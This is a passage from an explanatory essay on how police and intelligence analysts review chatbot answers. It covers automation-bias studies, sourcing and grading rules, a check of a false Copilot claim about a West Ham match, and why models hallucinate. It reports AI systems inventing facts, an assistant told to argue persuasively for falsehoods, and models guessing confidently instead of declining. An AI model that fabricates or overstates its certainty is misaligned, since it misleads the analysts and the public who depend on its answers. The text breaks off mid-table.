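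Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People would probably overestimate a model less if it were usually correct. The discrimination gap is more worrying for human review, because a reviewer has to pick out the few wrong answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants could also overrule the model. When they did, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Reviewing without looking anything up therefore made the results slightly worse.

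Experience doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between the two. The researchers instructed the bad assistant to argue for falsehoods and picked questions that people find hard, so it was probably more misleading than an ordinary chatbot. Still, analysts rarely find out whether a claim in a briefing was true, so they could use a chatbot for years and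 learn little about how often it is wrong.

### Police, soldiers and analysts

No published experiment appears to have measured how many faulty citations working police officers or intelligence analysts catch in a chatbot's answers. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites research on London police using live facial recognition, who judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports an experiment in which officials trusted a mock predictive-policing system's recommendations if these confirmed their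 professional judgement. A reviewer who does this may question a surprising claim but accept a false one he expected, as the police in Birmingham seem to have done with the claims about Amsterdam.

Other studies show that AI can help analysts, but they don't measure how well people check it. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people 50 news articles, only about a third of them directly useful, and asked them to brief a commander on a poison gas attack in Syria. Under time pressure, participants with an AI search tool wrote better assessments than those without it, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. The participants with the tool were no more confident in their sources, so it did not seem to give them false assurance. But the researchers had chosen the articles and required a source for every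 answer, advantages that an analyst searching the open web doesn't have.

In computer security, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or added errors. When analysts worked with a model, they saved effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. But a readable summary may still contain a mistake that the analyst missed. The 25 security practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) named over-reliance as a central concern.

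Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it used 40% more distinct sources, yet their forecast errors rose by 59%. The researchers think the analysts struggled to combine so much information. A threat assessment that cites more sources could likewise be worse.

### Do results from the public apply to professionals?

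*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that military cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did in the easier rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. Many of those rounds had correct advice. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. This result is evidence against Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument that the public could stand in for military staff on this task because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ.

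Training is one possible reason, as West Point teaches cadets about AI and its limits. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, which is sensible. The matched public sample made almost no distinction. Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than a coin toss, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became common in between.

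Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. The 45% figure is doubtful because they may have included every easier round with AI advice, even when the advice agreed with the person's first answer. That would give about the number of rounds they analysed for the public, which was 1,592. People who were right from the start and kept their answer would then be counted as rejecting correct advice.

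The direction of the lay results probably applies to analysts, but the size may not. Analysts see the same confident prose and links, and the London officers show that people can overestimate a system they use at work. But analysts have more training and more to lose from a mistake than participants in an online study, and they may already know which sources on their subject are bad. However, deadlines and heavy workloads leave them less time to check. The cadets' results suggest that trained staff may make fewer errors than the public, but the cadets were looking at pictures of aircraft, so their results are a poor basis for estimating how many links a busy police analyst opens.

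### When each reviewer relies on the last

Organisations often respond to this problem by adding reviewers. Suppose a false claim goes to three reviewers, each of whom opens the source half the time and always spots the mistake when they do. If they decide independently whether to open it, the chance that all three miss the mistake is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

If the second and third reviewers assume that the first has checked, and open the source only one time in ten, the claim survives with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 41%. If the first reviewer also opens it only one time in ten, because two colleagues will read the report after him, the probability rises to 0.9³, or about 73%. With a single reviewer who knew that nobody else would check, and opened the source half the time, it would be 50%.

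These numbers are invented, and the experiments above mostly tested people working alone, so they don't show how much reviewers relax in practice. But there are other reasons to expect reviewers to miss the same errors. Three people who judge a claim by whether it sounds plausible will all pass a plausible falsehood, however carefully they read it. Later reviewers may also have less to check, because the chatbot's links can disappear when an analyst pastes its answer into a report under his own name. In Birmingham, the outside reviewers relied on the force's account. An extra reviewer helps most if he checks the source himself, or at least knows whether anyone else has.

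### What gets people to check

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on reducing over-reliance on AI. One method is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. An analyst could write down what he already knows about a group, and how sure he is, before asking the chatbot. This is harder if he is asking because he knows nothing about the question.

An AI's explanations can increase over-reliance on its output, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This is a good reason to show the relevant source passage beside each claim. An analyst can compare two sentences in a few seconds but may not have time to check a linked 60-page report. The evidence that showing passages helps is indirect, though, and a passage without its context could mislead the analyst.

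Awareness of past failures may help too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the civil servants did not follow advice selectively. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, but they had no comparable group from before it.

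More accurate chatbots could make people check sources less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who opens fifty links and finds nothing wrong will be tempted to skip the next one.

Accountability could counter this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers give reasons whether they agree or disagree with a system, and that organisations audit a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. If the auditors open the sources and tell reviewers what they missed, reviewers would also get the feedback that people in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed to tell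 a good assistant from a bad one.

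## Sourcing rules from intelligence and OSINT, applied to chatbot answers

A reviewer who opens a source still has to decide how far to trust it and then report that judgment to the next reader. Intelligence agencies and police forces wrote rules for both tasks long before chatbots existed. Most of the rules still work, but they were written to assess people, documents and web pages, so an analyst has to decide how to classify a chatbot before applying them.

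### Citing the original

American intelligence agencies follow ICD 206, a 2015 directive titled *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. It requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or make a judgement that depends on one. The endnote should point to the "most original source" that contains the information in a usable form, so an analyst who learns of a court ruling from a newspaper should cite the ruling.

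Each endnote gives the originator, title, date and enough detail for a reader to retrieve the source. The date alone can expose an error, as it would have when Copilot relied on a 2006 article to describe a bird flu vaccine trial as under way.

The analyst should also describe what makes a source strong or weak, such as its access to the facts, its motives, possible bias or deception, and the age of its information. ODNI strongly encourages a summary of all the sources that explains which matter most to the key judgements and which corroborate or contradict each other. Background reading goes in a separate list, which analysts may not pad to show how much they read. A research agent's references can mix background pages with pages that support the argument, so an analyst can't simply paste them in.

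Agencies must keep a record, for at least a year, of any source that may change or disappear. The directive's examples include internet postings, phone calls and the transcript of a chat session. In 2015 "chat session" probably meant a chat between people, but the rule suits a chat with a chatbot just as well.

A companion standard, ICS 206-01, applies these rules to public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that the December 2024 version replaced a non-public document from 2017, covers citations of generative AI, and calls on agencies to minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. A chatbot's answer pasted into a briefing would be unevaluated data of this kind.

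Pangea Research, which publishes guides for open-source investigators, explains that under the standard, if a provider is not the original source, the citation should state who created the data, where it is hosted and what anyone has changed. ChatGPT cited an article on an Azerbaijani website in an answer about alleged Ukrainian war crimes. An analyst who followed this rule would have noticed that the article came from the Russian broadcaster RT.

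The standard requires enough detail about an AI tool for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. Ervin Zubic's checklist in *ICS 206–01* lists the tool's name, the model version and settings, the origin of the training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall. An analyst with an ordinary Copilot licence can record the name and perhaps the version, but will rarely know what data the model was trained on or how often it is wrong on similar questions.

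### Letters and numbers

Other systems reduce the judgement to a grade. The Admiralty code, which began in British naval intelligence, grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. NATO forces still use it. Police in England and Wales use the 3x5x2 system, set out in the College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report*.

| | Admiralty code | Police 3x5x2 |
|---|---|---|
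| Source | A completely reliable; B usually reliable; C fairly reliable; D not usually reliable; E unreliable; F cannot be judged | 1 reliable; 2 untested; 3 not reliable |
| Information | 1 confirmed by other sources; 2 probably true; 3 possibly true; 4 doubtful; 5 improbable; 6 cannot be judged | A known directly to the source; B known indirectly but corroborated; C known indirectly; D not known; E suspected false |
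| Handling | None | P may be shared; C may be shared with conditions |

The two systems reverse the letters and numbers, so a "B" describes the source on a NATO document and the information on a police report. The Admiralty code's information scale rates how likely the information is to be true, while the police scale mostly records how the source came to know it. The police scale is more useful for chatbot answers, because an analyst can often trace how a claim arose even when he has no idea how probable it is.

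A police source counts as reliable only if it is competent and its past information has proved true. The College gives closed-circuit television as an example of a machine that can qualify, but someone has to record how often the machine is right. Avon and Somerset Police's *Policies and training on the use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, explains that the force has no central count of errors in AI output and no system that could produce one. Greater Manchester Police have no count either. Neither force could therefore use its own figures to justify grading Copilot 1, the grade for a reliable source.

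A source that nobody can identify is graded 2 by default, and information that nobody can assess is graded D. An anonymous call to the charity Crimestoppers can receive both grades.

Under the College's rules, the text of an intelligence report must not reveal whether the source was human or technical, in order to protect informants. The reasons for a low grade go in a risk assessment that stays inside the intelligence unit. An officer in another force who reads a chatbot's claim might therefore have no warning except the "2D" grade beside it.

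The College of Policing finished its first full review of its intelligence guidance since 2013 in January 2026 (*Updated intelligence management APP available*, 2026). It announced this the day after Craig Guildford, then chief constable of West Midlands Police, wrote to MPs about Copilot. The guidance's instructions on grading do not mention AI.

### Capturing and verifying a page

Grades are of little use if the page disappears. The Berkeley Protocol, first published in 2020 by the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, is a guide for investigators who may have to defend online evidence in court. It advises them to save the web address, the page's underlying code, an image of the full page, and any embedded pictures or video. It also advises them to record who collected the material and when, and to calculate a hash, a short string of characters computed from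 a file. If the file later changes, recalculating the hash will give a different string.

Under the protocol, investigators verify an item by looking into who posted it, examining the file for technical signs of its origin, and comparing its content with what they know of the place and time.

Bellingcat, which investigates wars and crimes using public material, matches buildings, roads and shadows in a video to satellite images, and usually publishes the comparison so that readers can repeat it. A chatbot's summary of the same video gives readers no such comparison to check. Bellingcat also offers a free program, Auto Archiver, that saves posts and videos in case they are deleted.

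### What police guidance adds

British police guidance on generative AI makes users responsible for its output but is vague about how to check it. The College's national Copilot course has the motto "Use. Check. Own." and holds users accountable for whatever Copilot produces. Kent Police lets staff compile intelligence briefings with Copilot if they verify its sources, but its rules do not mention grading. Avon and Somerset also tells staff to verify outputs, but none of its AI training is compulsory, and it has never audited its use of these tools.

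Police rules tell an officer to ask sources how they know something. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne in Police Professional, points out that this check can mislead when the source is a chatbot, because its explanation may be newly generated text rather than a record of how it produced the first answer. The analyst can ask for a link and open it, but shouldn't count the explanation as evidence.

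### Source, tool or intermediary?

ICD 206 defines a source as anything that supplies material for an analysis or affects it, with examples ranging from people to tweets, so a chatbot's answer qualifies. Pangea Research reads the 2024 standard the same way, comparing a model's training data to a human source's access and its accuracy rate to a human source's reliability. Treating the answer as a source makes sense because a chatbot can introduce a claim that appears on none of its source pages, and readers need to know where the claim came from.

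A single reliability grade for Copilot would give an analyst very little information. A reliability grade sums up a source's track record, which makes sense for an informant who reports on one gang or a camera that watches one street. But Copilot may answer one question from a court record and the next from a rival group's blog, and Microsoft may change the model in between.

A chatbot may be a collection tool, but unlike a search engine, it rewrites the pages it finds. An investigator who uses Google to find a fact on a court's website can cite the website without citing Google, because Google delivers the page unaltered. When chatbots rewrote pages, the citation audits found many claims that the pages did not support.

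A chatbot is more like an interpreter. Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson had a similar role between the Dutch commanders and his colleagues in Birmingham. His colleagues did not hear the call, so what they learned depended on what he understood and wrote down. Police grade information that somebody has passed on as C unless there is independent first-hand evidence for it. A chatbot did not witness the rally, so its account can never be graded A.

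How an analyst should record a chatbot's claim depends on whether he has found it on the page the chatbot cites. If he opens the page and finds the claim there, he should grade and cite the page, and mention the chatbot only in his working notes. If he has not opened the page, the claim is a lead and should stay out of the assessment. If there is no page, or the page does not contain the claim, he should treat the claim like an anonymous tip and grade it 2D.

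Some chatbot outputs have no source page to cite, such as a count of the threats in 2,000 posts or a translation of a long exchange. The analyst then relies on the output itself, so he should cite the tool as a source, along with its version, his instructions and its error rate on a sample that a person has checked. America's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency goes further for products that no human has worked on. It labels them as entirely machine-generated so that commanders and the president can ask more questions, according to Station HYPO, which quotes the trade publication Breaking Defense.

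### One claim from answer to assessment

Suppose the analyst in the invented Port Ansel case asks what happened at the Quayside League's rally in May, and the chatbot answers that a man carried a knife, with a link to a local news site. He copies the claim as a single sentence and opens the link. The article says police were checking an unconfirmed report of a knife. It names the police press office, so he finds the original statement, which says a member of the public rang to report a knife.

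He can now grade the police statement 1C, because the press office is a reliable source for what callers told the police, but the police did not see a knife. Reaching 1B would take separate first-hand evidence, such as an officer's body-worn video. He then searches, in neutral words, for a later statement and finds the court ruling that cleared League members of the nearby fight. The ruling doesn't mention a knife.

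His sentence becomes "A caller reported a knife near the rally; police had not confirmed it (1C)", with the police statement as its source. The new version is less dramatic than the chatbot's and much weaker evidence that the League plans violence.

### What to keep

The analyst should save the exact prompt and the full answer with its links, not just the sentence he used. He should note the product, the model if the screen shows it, the time, whether web search was on, and any earlier messages in the conversation. Copilot also displays the query it sent to the search engine, which he should copy. He should archive every page he relies on. Answers change from day to day, so asking the same question later will not reliably reproduce the original.

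The prompt is worth saving, which takes only a few seconds. The published evidence doesn't show whether a loaded question produced the false claims about Amsterdam, because the wording of the Copilot query is missing. Cooke complained more widely that West Midlands Police officers had made some records long after the events, and he saw no evidence of notes made at the time for several key documents.

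Relying on the chatbot's own history is risky. In Kent, users can look back at their Copilot chats for only 60 days, while ODNI requires a year for sources that may vanish. The West Midlands intelligence manager ran his search on 5 September 2025. Under a 60-day limit, the search would have disappeared from his history on 4 November, two days before the match and almost three weeks before The Sunday Times questioned the force's report. Kent's auditors may be able to recover prompts for longer, but colleagues checking a briefing can't.

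### When two chatbots agree

Under the police rules, an analyst who doubts Copilot's answer cannot corroborate it by getting the same answer from ChatGPT, because ChatGPT has no first-hand knowledge. An indirect claim rises from C to B only if separate, first-hand intelligence supports it, and the College tells staff to make sure that the two do not share an original source.

Copilot and ChatGPT may be drawing on the same original source, so the analyst has to trace each answer back to its source. If Copilot's link leads to a court ruling and ChatGPT's leads to a bystander's video, he has two independent sources. Their agreement is valuable, and would be just as valuable if he had found both with one chatbot. If both links lead back to the rival's blog, he should count them as one source.

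Disagreement between chatbots is more useful than agreement. If one reports twelve arrests and the other reports none, at least one must be wrong, and the analyst has learned with little effort what to check.

### Checking the West Ham match

The police report of 24 October 2025 stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in Britain was "against West Ham United in the UEFA Europa Conference League group stage", on 9 November 2023. The clubs and UEFA, the European football authority, keep records of which teams played, in which competition and on what date.

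West Ham United's *Paquetá strike downs Olympiacos at London Stadium* (2023) describes a 1–0 home win over Olympiacos in the Europa League. UEFA also lists Olympiacos as West Ham's opponent on the third and fourth matchdays of that season. A club plays in only one European group stage at a time, so West Ham almost certainly had no group match in the Conference League that season.

The date is harder to confirm because the heading of West Ham's own report puts the Olympiacos match on Saturday 4 November. An analyst who relied on that heading alone might conclude that the club didn't play on the 9th. Sports Mole (2023) dates the match to 9 November at 8pm and reports that West Ham lost at Brentford on the afternoon of the 4th. Sky Sports' *West Ham 1-0 Olympiakos* (2023) carries an Associated Press photograph from the stadium with the caption "Thursday, Nov. 9, 2023". The club's heading is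 wrong, so even a good source can need checking against another.

The other club, Maccabi Tel Aviv, published a report of its 3–1 win over the Ukrainian side Zorya Luhansk in Lublin, Poland, on matchday four of the Conference League. The report gives no date, but the Ukrainian Association of Football's *Conference League. "Zorya" lost to "Maccabi" for the second time* dates the match to 9 November. TNT Sports' *Zorya Luhansk* (2023) gives the same date and lists the kick-off at 20:00.

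Lord Mann was therefore right when he told MPs from memory that the clubs had played other opponents that day. The police report gave the correct date and competition for Maccabi's match but the wrong opponent and country. This is consistent with Copilot, or a page it read, having merged two matches from the same evening, but doesn't prove it.

Small details in these reports can also help show whether sources are independent. West Ham and Sky both give the attendance as 55,811, presumably from one announcement, so their agreement on that number adds no evidence. Maccabi credits Zorya's goal to Horbach in the 73rd minute, while TNT credits Alefirenko in the 74th. One of them has the scorer wrong, but the difference suggests that neither simply copied the other, so their agreement on the teams and the score is more convincing.

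Cooke's letter does not mention any grade for the police's claim. The grades it deserved would look something like this.

| Claim | 3x5x2 | Admiralty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham, before the check | 2D | F6 | Nobody had established where Copilot got it |
| The same claim, after the check | 3E | E5 | Both clubs were playing other opponents that evening |
| West Ham played Olympiacos and Maccabi played Zorya | 1A | B1 | The clubs took part, and other records confirm the matches and the date |

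The source grade in the second row is debatable, because if a false web page misled Copilot, the 3 belongs to that page. Either way, a "2D" beside the claim in September would have shown the commanders that nobody had verified it, and the College's guidance would have directed them to seek corroboration before acting.

The check shows that the match did not happen, but not when Maccabi last played in Britain. Mann named a match at Chelsea, but an analyst who needed the answer would have to check Maccabi's European record. The analyst would also have to be careful with later accounts of the affair. Thorne's article, which warns about false information from AI, says Copilot described disorder at an earlier match "between the two clubs", which would mean Aston Villa and Maccabi. The police's sentence, which Cooke quotes in full, names West Ham and does not mention disorder. ODNI's rule about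 using the most original source is meant to prevent this kind of discrepancy.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Some experiments cast doubt on grading. In the 1970s Michael Samet found that US Army intelligence officers attached quite different probabilities to the same Admiralty grade. Earlier army research found that graders tended to give matching pairs such as B2 or C3, as though a source's reliability settled whether its information was true. The police scale has similar problems. An officer could justify grading Copilot 2, because nobody has substantiated its answers, or 3, because he has reason to doubt its competence.

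A simpler scale may make grading more consistent, which is partly why British police cut their source scale from five levels to three from about 2016, according to Pangea Research. But people may agree more on a short scale just because it has fewer options. ODNI's approach of describing the source in words avoids some of the problem, since "a rival group's blog, no named witness" means much the same to everyone. The most important fact about a chatbot's claim is whether anybody has opened the source and found the claim there, and analysts who disagree over whether a source is a B or a C can still agree on that.

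The complaint about time is partly right. Thorne, who favours checking, accepts that it uses up some of the time that AI saves. Still, checking an answer is often quicker than finding one. The West Ham check needs two club reports and a dated listing, and would probably take an experienced analyst less than fifteen minutes. But if every sentence of a research agent's sixty-page report needs the same checking, the analyst may do better to ask narrower questions and write the report himself.

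Some analysts might also reply that they can no longer reach certain material without these tools. A chatbot can find a paragraph in a language that the analyst does not read, or a post buried among thousands. This is a good argument for using chatbots to search but a weaker one for trusting their summaries, because once the tool has found the post, the analyst can open it, archive it and ask a speaker of the language to read it. If the post has since vanished, he can report what the tool returned and grade it 2D. He should not drop the item, since the threat may be real, but he should not present it as established either.

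### How much checking is enough

Analysts cannot trace every date and place name to its origin, and the American rules do not require them to. According to Pangea Research, ICS 206-01 calls for full citations and descriptions of source quality in an analysed assessment, but only the identity of each source in a product such as a daily media summary. ODNI also lets an agency issue a product without full sourcing in an emergency if it reissues the product with the sources within 30 days. That would be too late for a rally on Saturday, so a police analyst in a hurry needs to mark the unchecked claims in the first version.

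An analyst can decide how thoroughly to check a claim by asking what would happen if it were false. If the League's rally starts at two o'clock and the, chatbot's answer gives three, a commander might post officers an hour late, but checking the organiser's notice is enough to prevent that. If the answer wrongly states that League members carry knives, the force might search or ban people for no reason. For a claim this serious, the analyst should find the root source, look for an independent one, search for evidence against the claim and ask a colleague to open the sources too. Claims about rare and dramatic events need the most care, because a larger share of such reports will be false.

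The test also identifies unnecessary claims. Guildford told MPs that the West Ham match was irrelevant to the ban. If so, the silver commander could have deleted the sentence about it more quickly than checking it. The claims that Maccabi fans had thrown people into a river and attacked Muslim taxi drivers needed checking, because they accused hundreds of people of violence and supported a decision to exclude them all.

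## How an assistant should state its uncertainty

After checking what he can, an analyst still has to tell a commander how much doubt remains. That is easier if the chatbot's answer shows which of its claims are doubtful and why. Intelligence agencies have spent decades working out how people should put doubt into words, and much of their advice also applies to chatbots.

### Likelihood and confidence

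An American intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". One reader could take that to mean a 20% chance and another 60%. The CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability* later argued that the drafters' duty was to decide how likely an attack was and then find words that conveyed exactly that.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the American directive ICD 203, ties each term for likelihood to a range of probabilities. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, the probability yardstick, which the College of Policing calls the agreed standard for intelligence analysis in the UK.

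| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

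The American and British probability scales differ most in the middle. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so a chatbot that uses these words should say which scale it follows. The British scale also explicitly covers whether something has already happened, which is what analysts usually ask chatbots.

Both governments separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in that estimate, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. An analyst might judge a fight at the Quayside League's next rally unlikely after reading ten years of court records, or after one hurried search. The likelihood is the same, but a commander should expect the second judgement to change more easily. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence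 that a fight is unlikely" breaks the rule. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low, and state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

An assistant's explanation of its confidence matters as much as the rating itself. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons was among those that stated confidence without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

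Some practitioners dislike the scale. A writer in The Cipher Brief calls it "restrictive and cumbersome" and says that the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call. The objection is fair for phone calls, but readers who don't share a scale will misunderstand each other. For example, the same writer treats "unlikely" as less than 30% and "likely" as stronger than "probable", whereas in ICD 203, "unlikely" can mean up to 45%, and "likely" and "probable" are synonyms.

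### Do models know when they may be wrong?

A chatbot can use the right words for uncertainty but apply them to the wrong claims. If it is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 claims it rates as 90% likely are true.

Good calibration is not enough to guide an analyst's checking. Suppose 70 of 100 claims about protest groups are true. A chatbot that gives every claim a 70% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help the analyst choose which claims to check first. Another chatbot gives 80 of the claims an 85% chance, and 68 of those are true. It gives the other 20 a 10% chance, and 2 of those are true. This chatbot is just as well calibrated, and an analyst who checks only those 20 claims will find 18 of the 30 false ones.

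Models can lose calibration during training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its first stage of training, on a large body of text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. In a 2023 study reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models hedge little because helpfulness and decisiveness take priority. These results come from old models, as does the finding that GPT-4o was poorly calibrated on threat reports, so they don't show how well current models are calibrated.

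Abstention is easier to measure than calibration, because a tester only has to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals. *Behold Mythos!* reports results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. The model ranked first for accuracy and on the overall index, which weighs correct recall against invented answers, but only 15th on the measure of how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined.

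An invented example shows how one model can do both. Each model below faces 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong | 25 | 10 |
| Declined | 5 | 40 |
| Right minus wrong | 45 | 40 |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | 26% | 17% |
| Share of questions not answered correctly that it got wrong | 83% | 20% |

Model A gives more right answers and scores higher when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. An analyst who wants to put a single answer in a threat assessment may still be better off with Model B, because it is wrong less often when it answers.

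Developers publish results from their own tests in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, says that the model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty. Fortune (2026) quotes a disclaimer that the published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result at any setting for how much work the model does, so somebody using a lower setting may get worse results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

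These statements suggest that newer models invent less, but an analyst cannot tell from "markedly improved" how often a model will make false reports when asked about small protest groups. He would learn more by asking his own chatbot fifty questions from his field, including some that no public source can answer, and counting the right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain hallucination in two steps. The first concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They prove that after its first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about equal to the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays. Most facts about a small group in one town are probably of this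 kind.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates, all wrong. An analyst can check for guessing by asking a model the same question several times, since a model that is guessing will often give a different answer each time. Identical answers are weaker evidence that the model is right, because it may have learned a false answer.

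A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". The second step of the argument is that developers train and choose models using tests that give no credit for this. Two models might each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. If one declines the remaining 40 and the other guesses and gets 10 of them right, a test that awards points only for right answers, one point each, gives the first model 60 and the second 70. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

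Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and to charge for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A model with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should decline. The table gives the expected score at other thresholds.

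| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Under the 75% rule the honest model still scores 60, while the guesser falls to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that ordinary tests reward guessing, but their proof does not establish how much of the remaining hallucination comes from those tests. They also propose the new scoring without training a model on it. Other causes are possible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a model may learn to sound sure even if the scoring of every written test changes.

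An analyst can use the same idea, setting a higher confidence threshold where a mistake would do more harm. He might accept 50% for a rally's start time, which he will check anyway, and require 90% before a chatbot tells him that somebody carried a knife. The instruction works only if the model can estimate its own accuracy. If only 70% of the answers it rates at 90% are right, each loses 2 points on average under the 90% rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 9 for a wrong one.

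### When the search finds too little

Searching the web reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer". Retrieved text can also make a bad guess harder to recognise. Suppose the search for the Port Ansel rally returns a newspaper article that gives the date and street and reports a fight, but doesn't identify the fighters. The model might have declined to answer if it had found nothing, but the article gives it enough detail to write a convincing paragraph and a link to cite. If it then writes that the fighters were "League members", the source will support everything in the paragraph except the most important claim, which is who fought.

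In the tests on office tasks and security alerts described earlier, models often treated an incomplete or empty search as though nothing were missing. Neither experiment counted how often a model should have declined to answer, but both suggest making the system check whether the retrieved passages answer the question before it starts to write.

### How readers respond to doubt

Small changes in wording have large effects on readers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Few people could explain the difference between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure", so a developer who picked one at random could change what readers do. Every published percentage is a multiple of four, which is consistent with about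 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The effect of a stated doubt may also depend on whose doubt it appears to be. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is uncertainty, but…" did. The 404 participants answered eight hard medical questions, and most participants had help from answers that Copilot had produced in 2023, half of which were wrong.

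| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no hedges | 81% | 64% |
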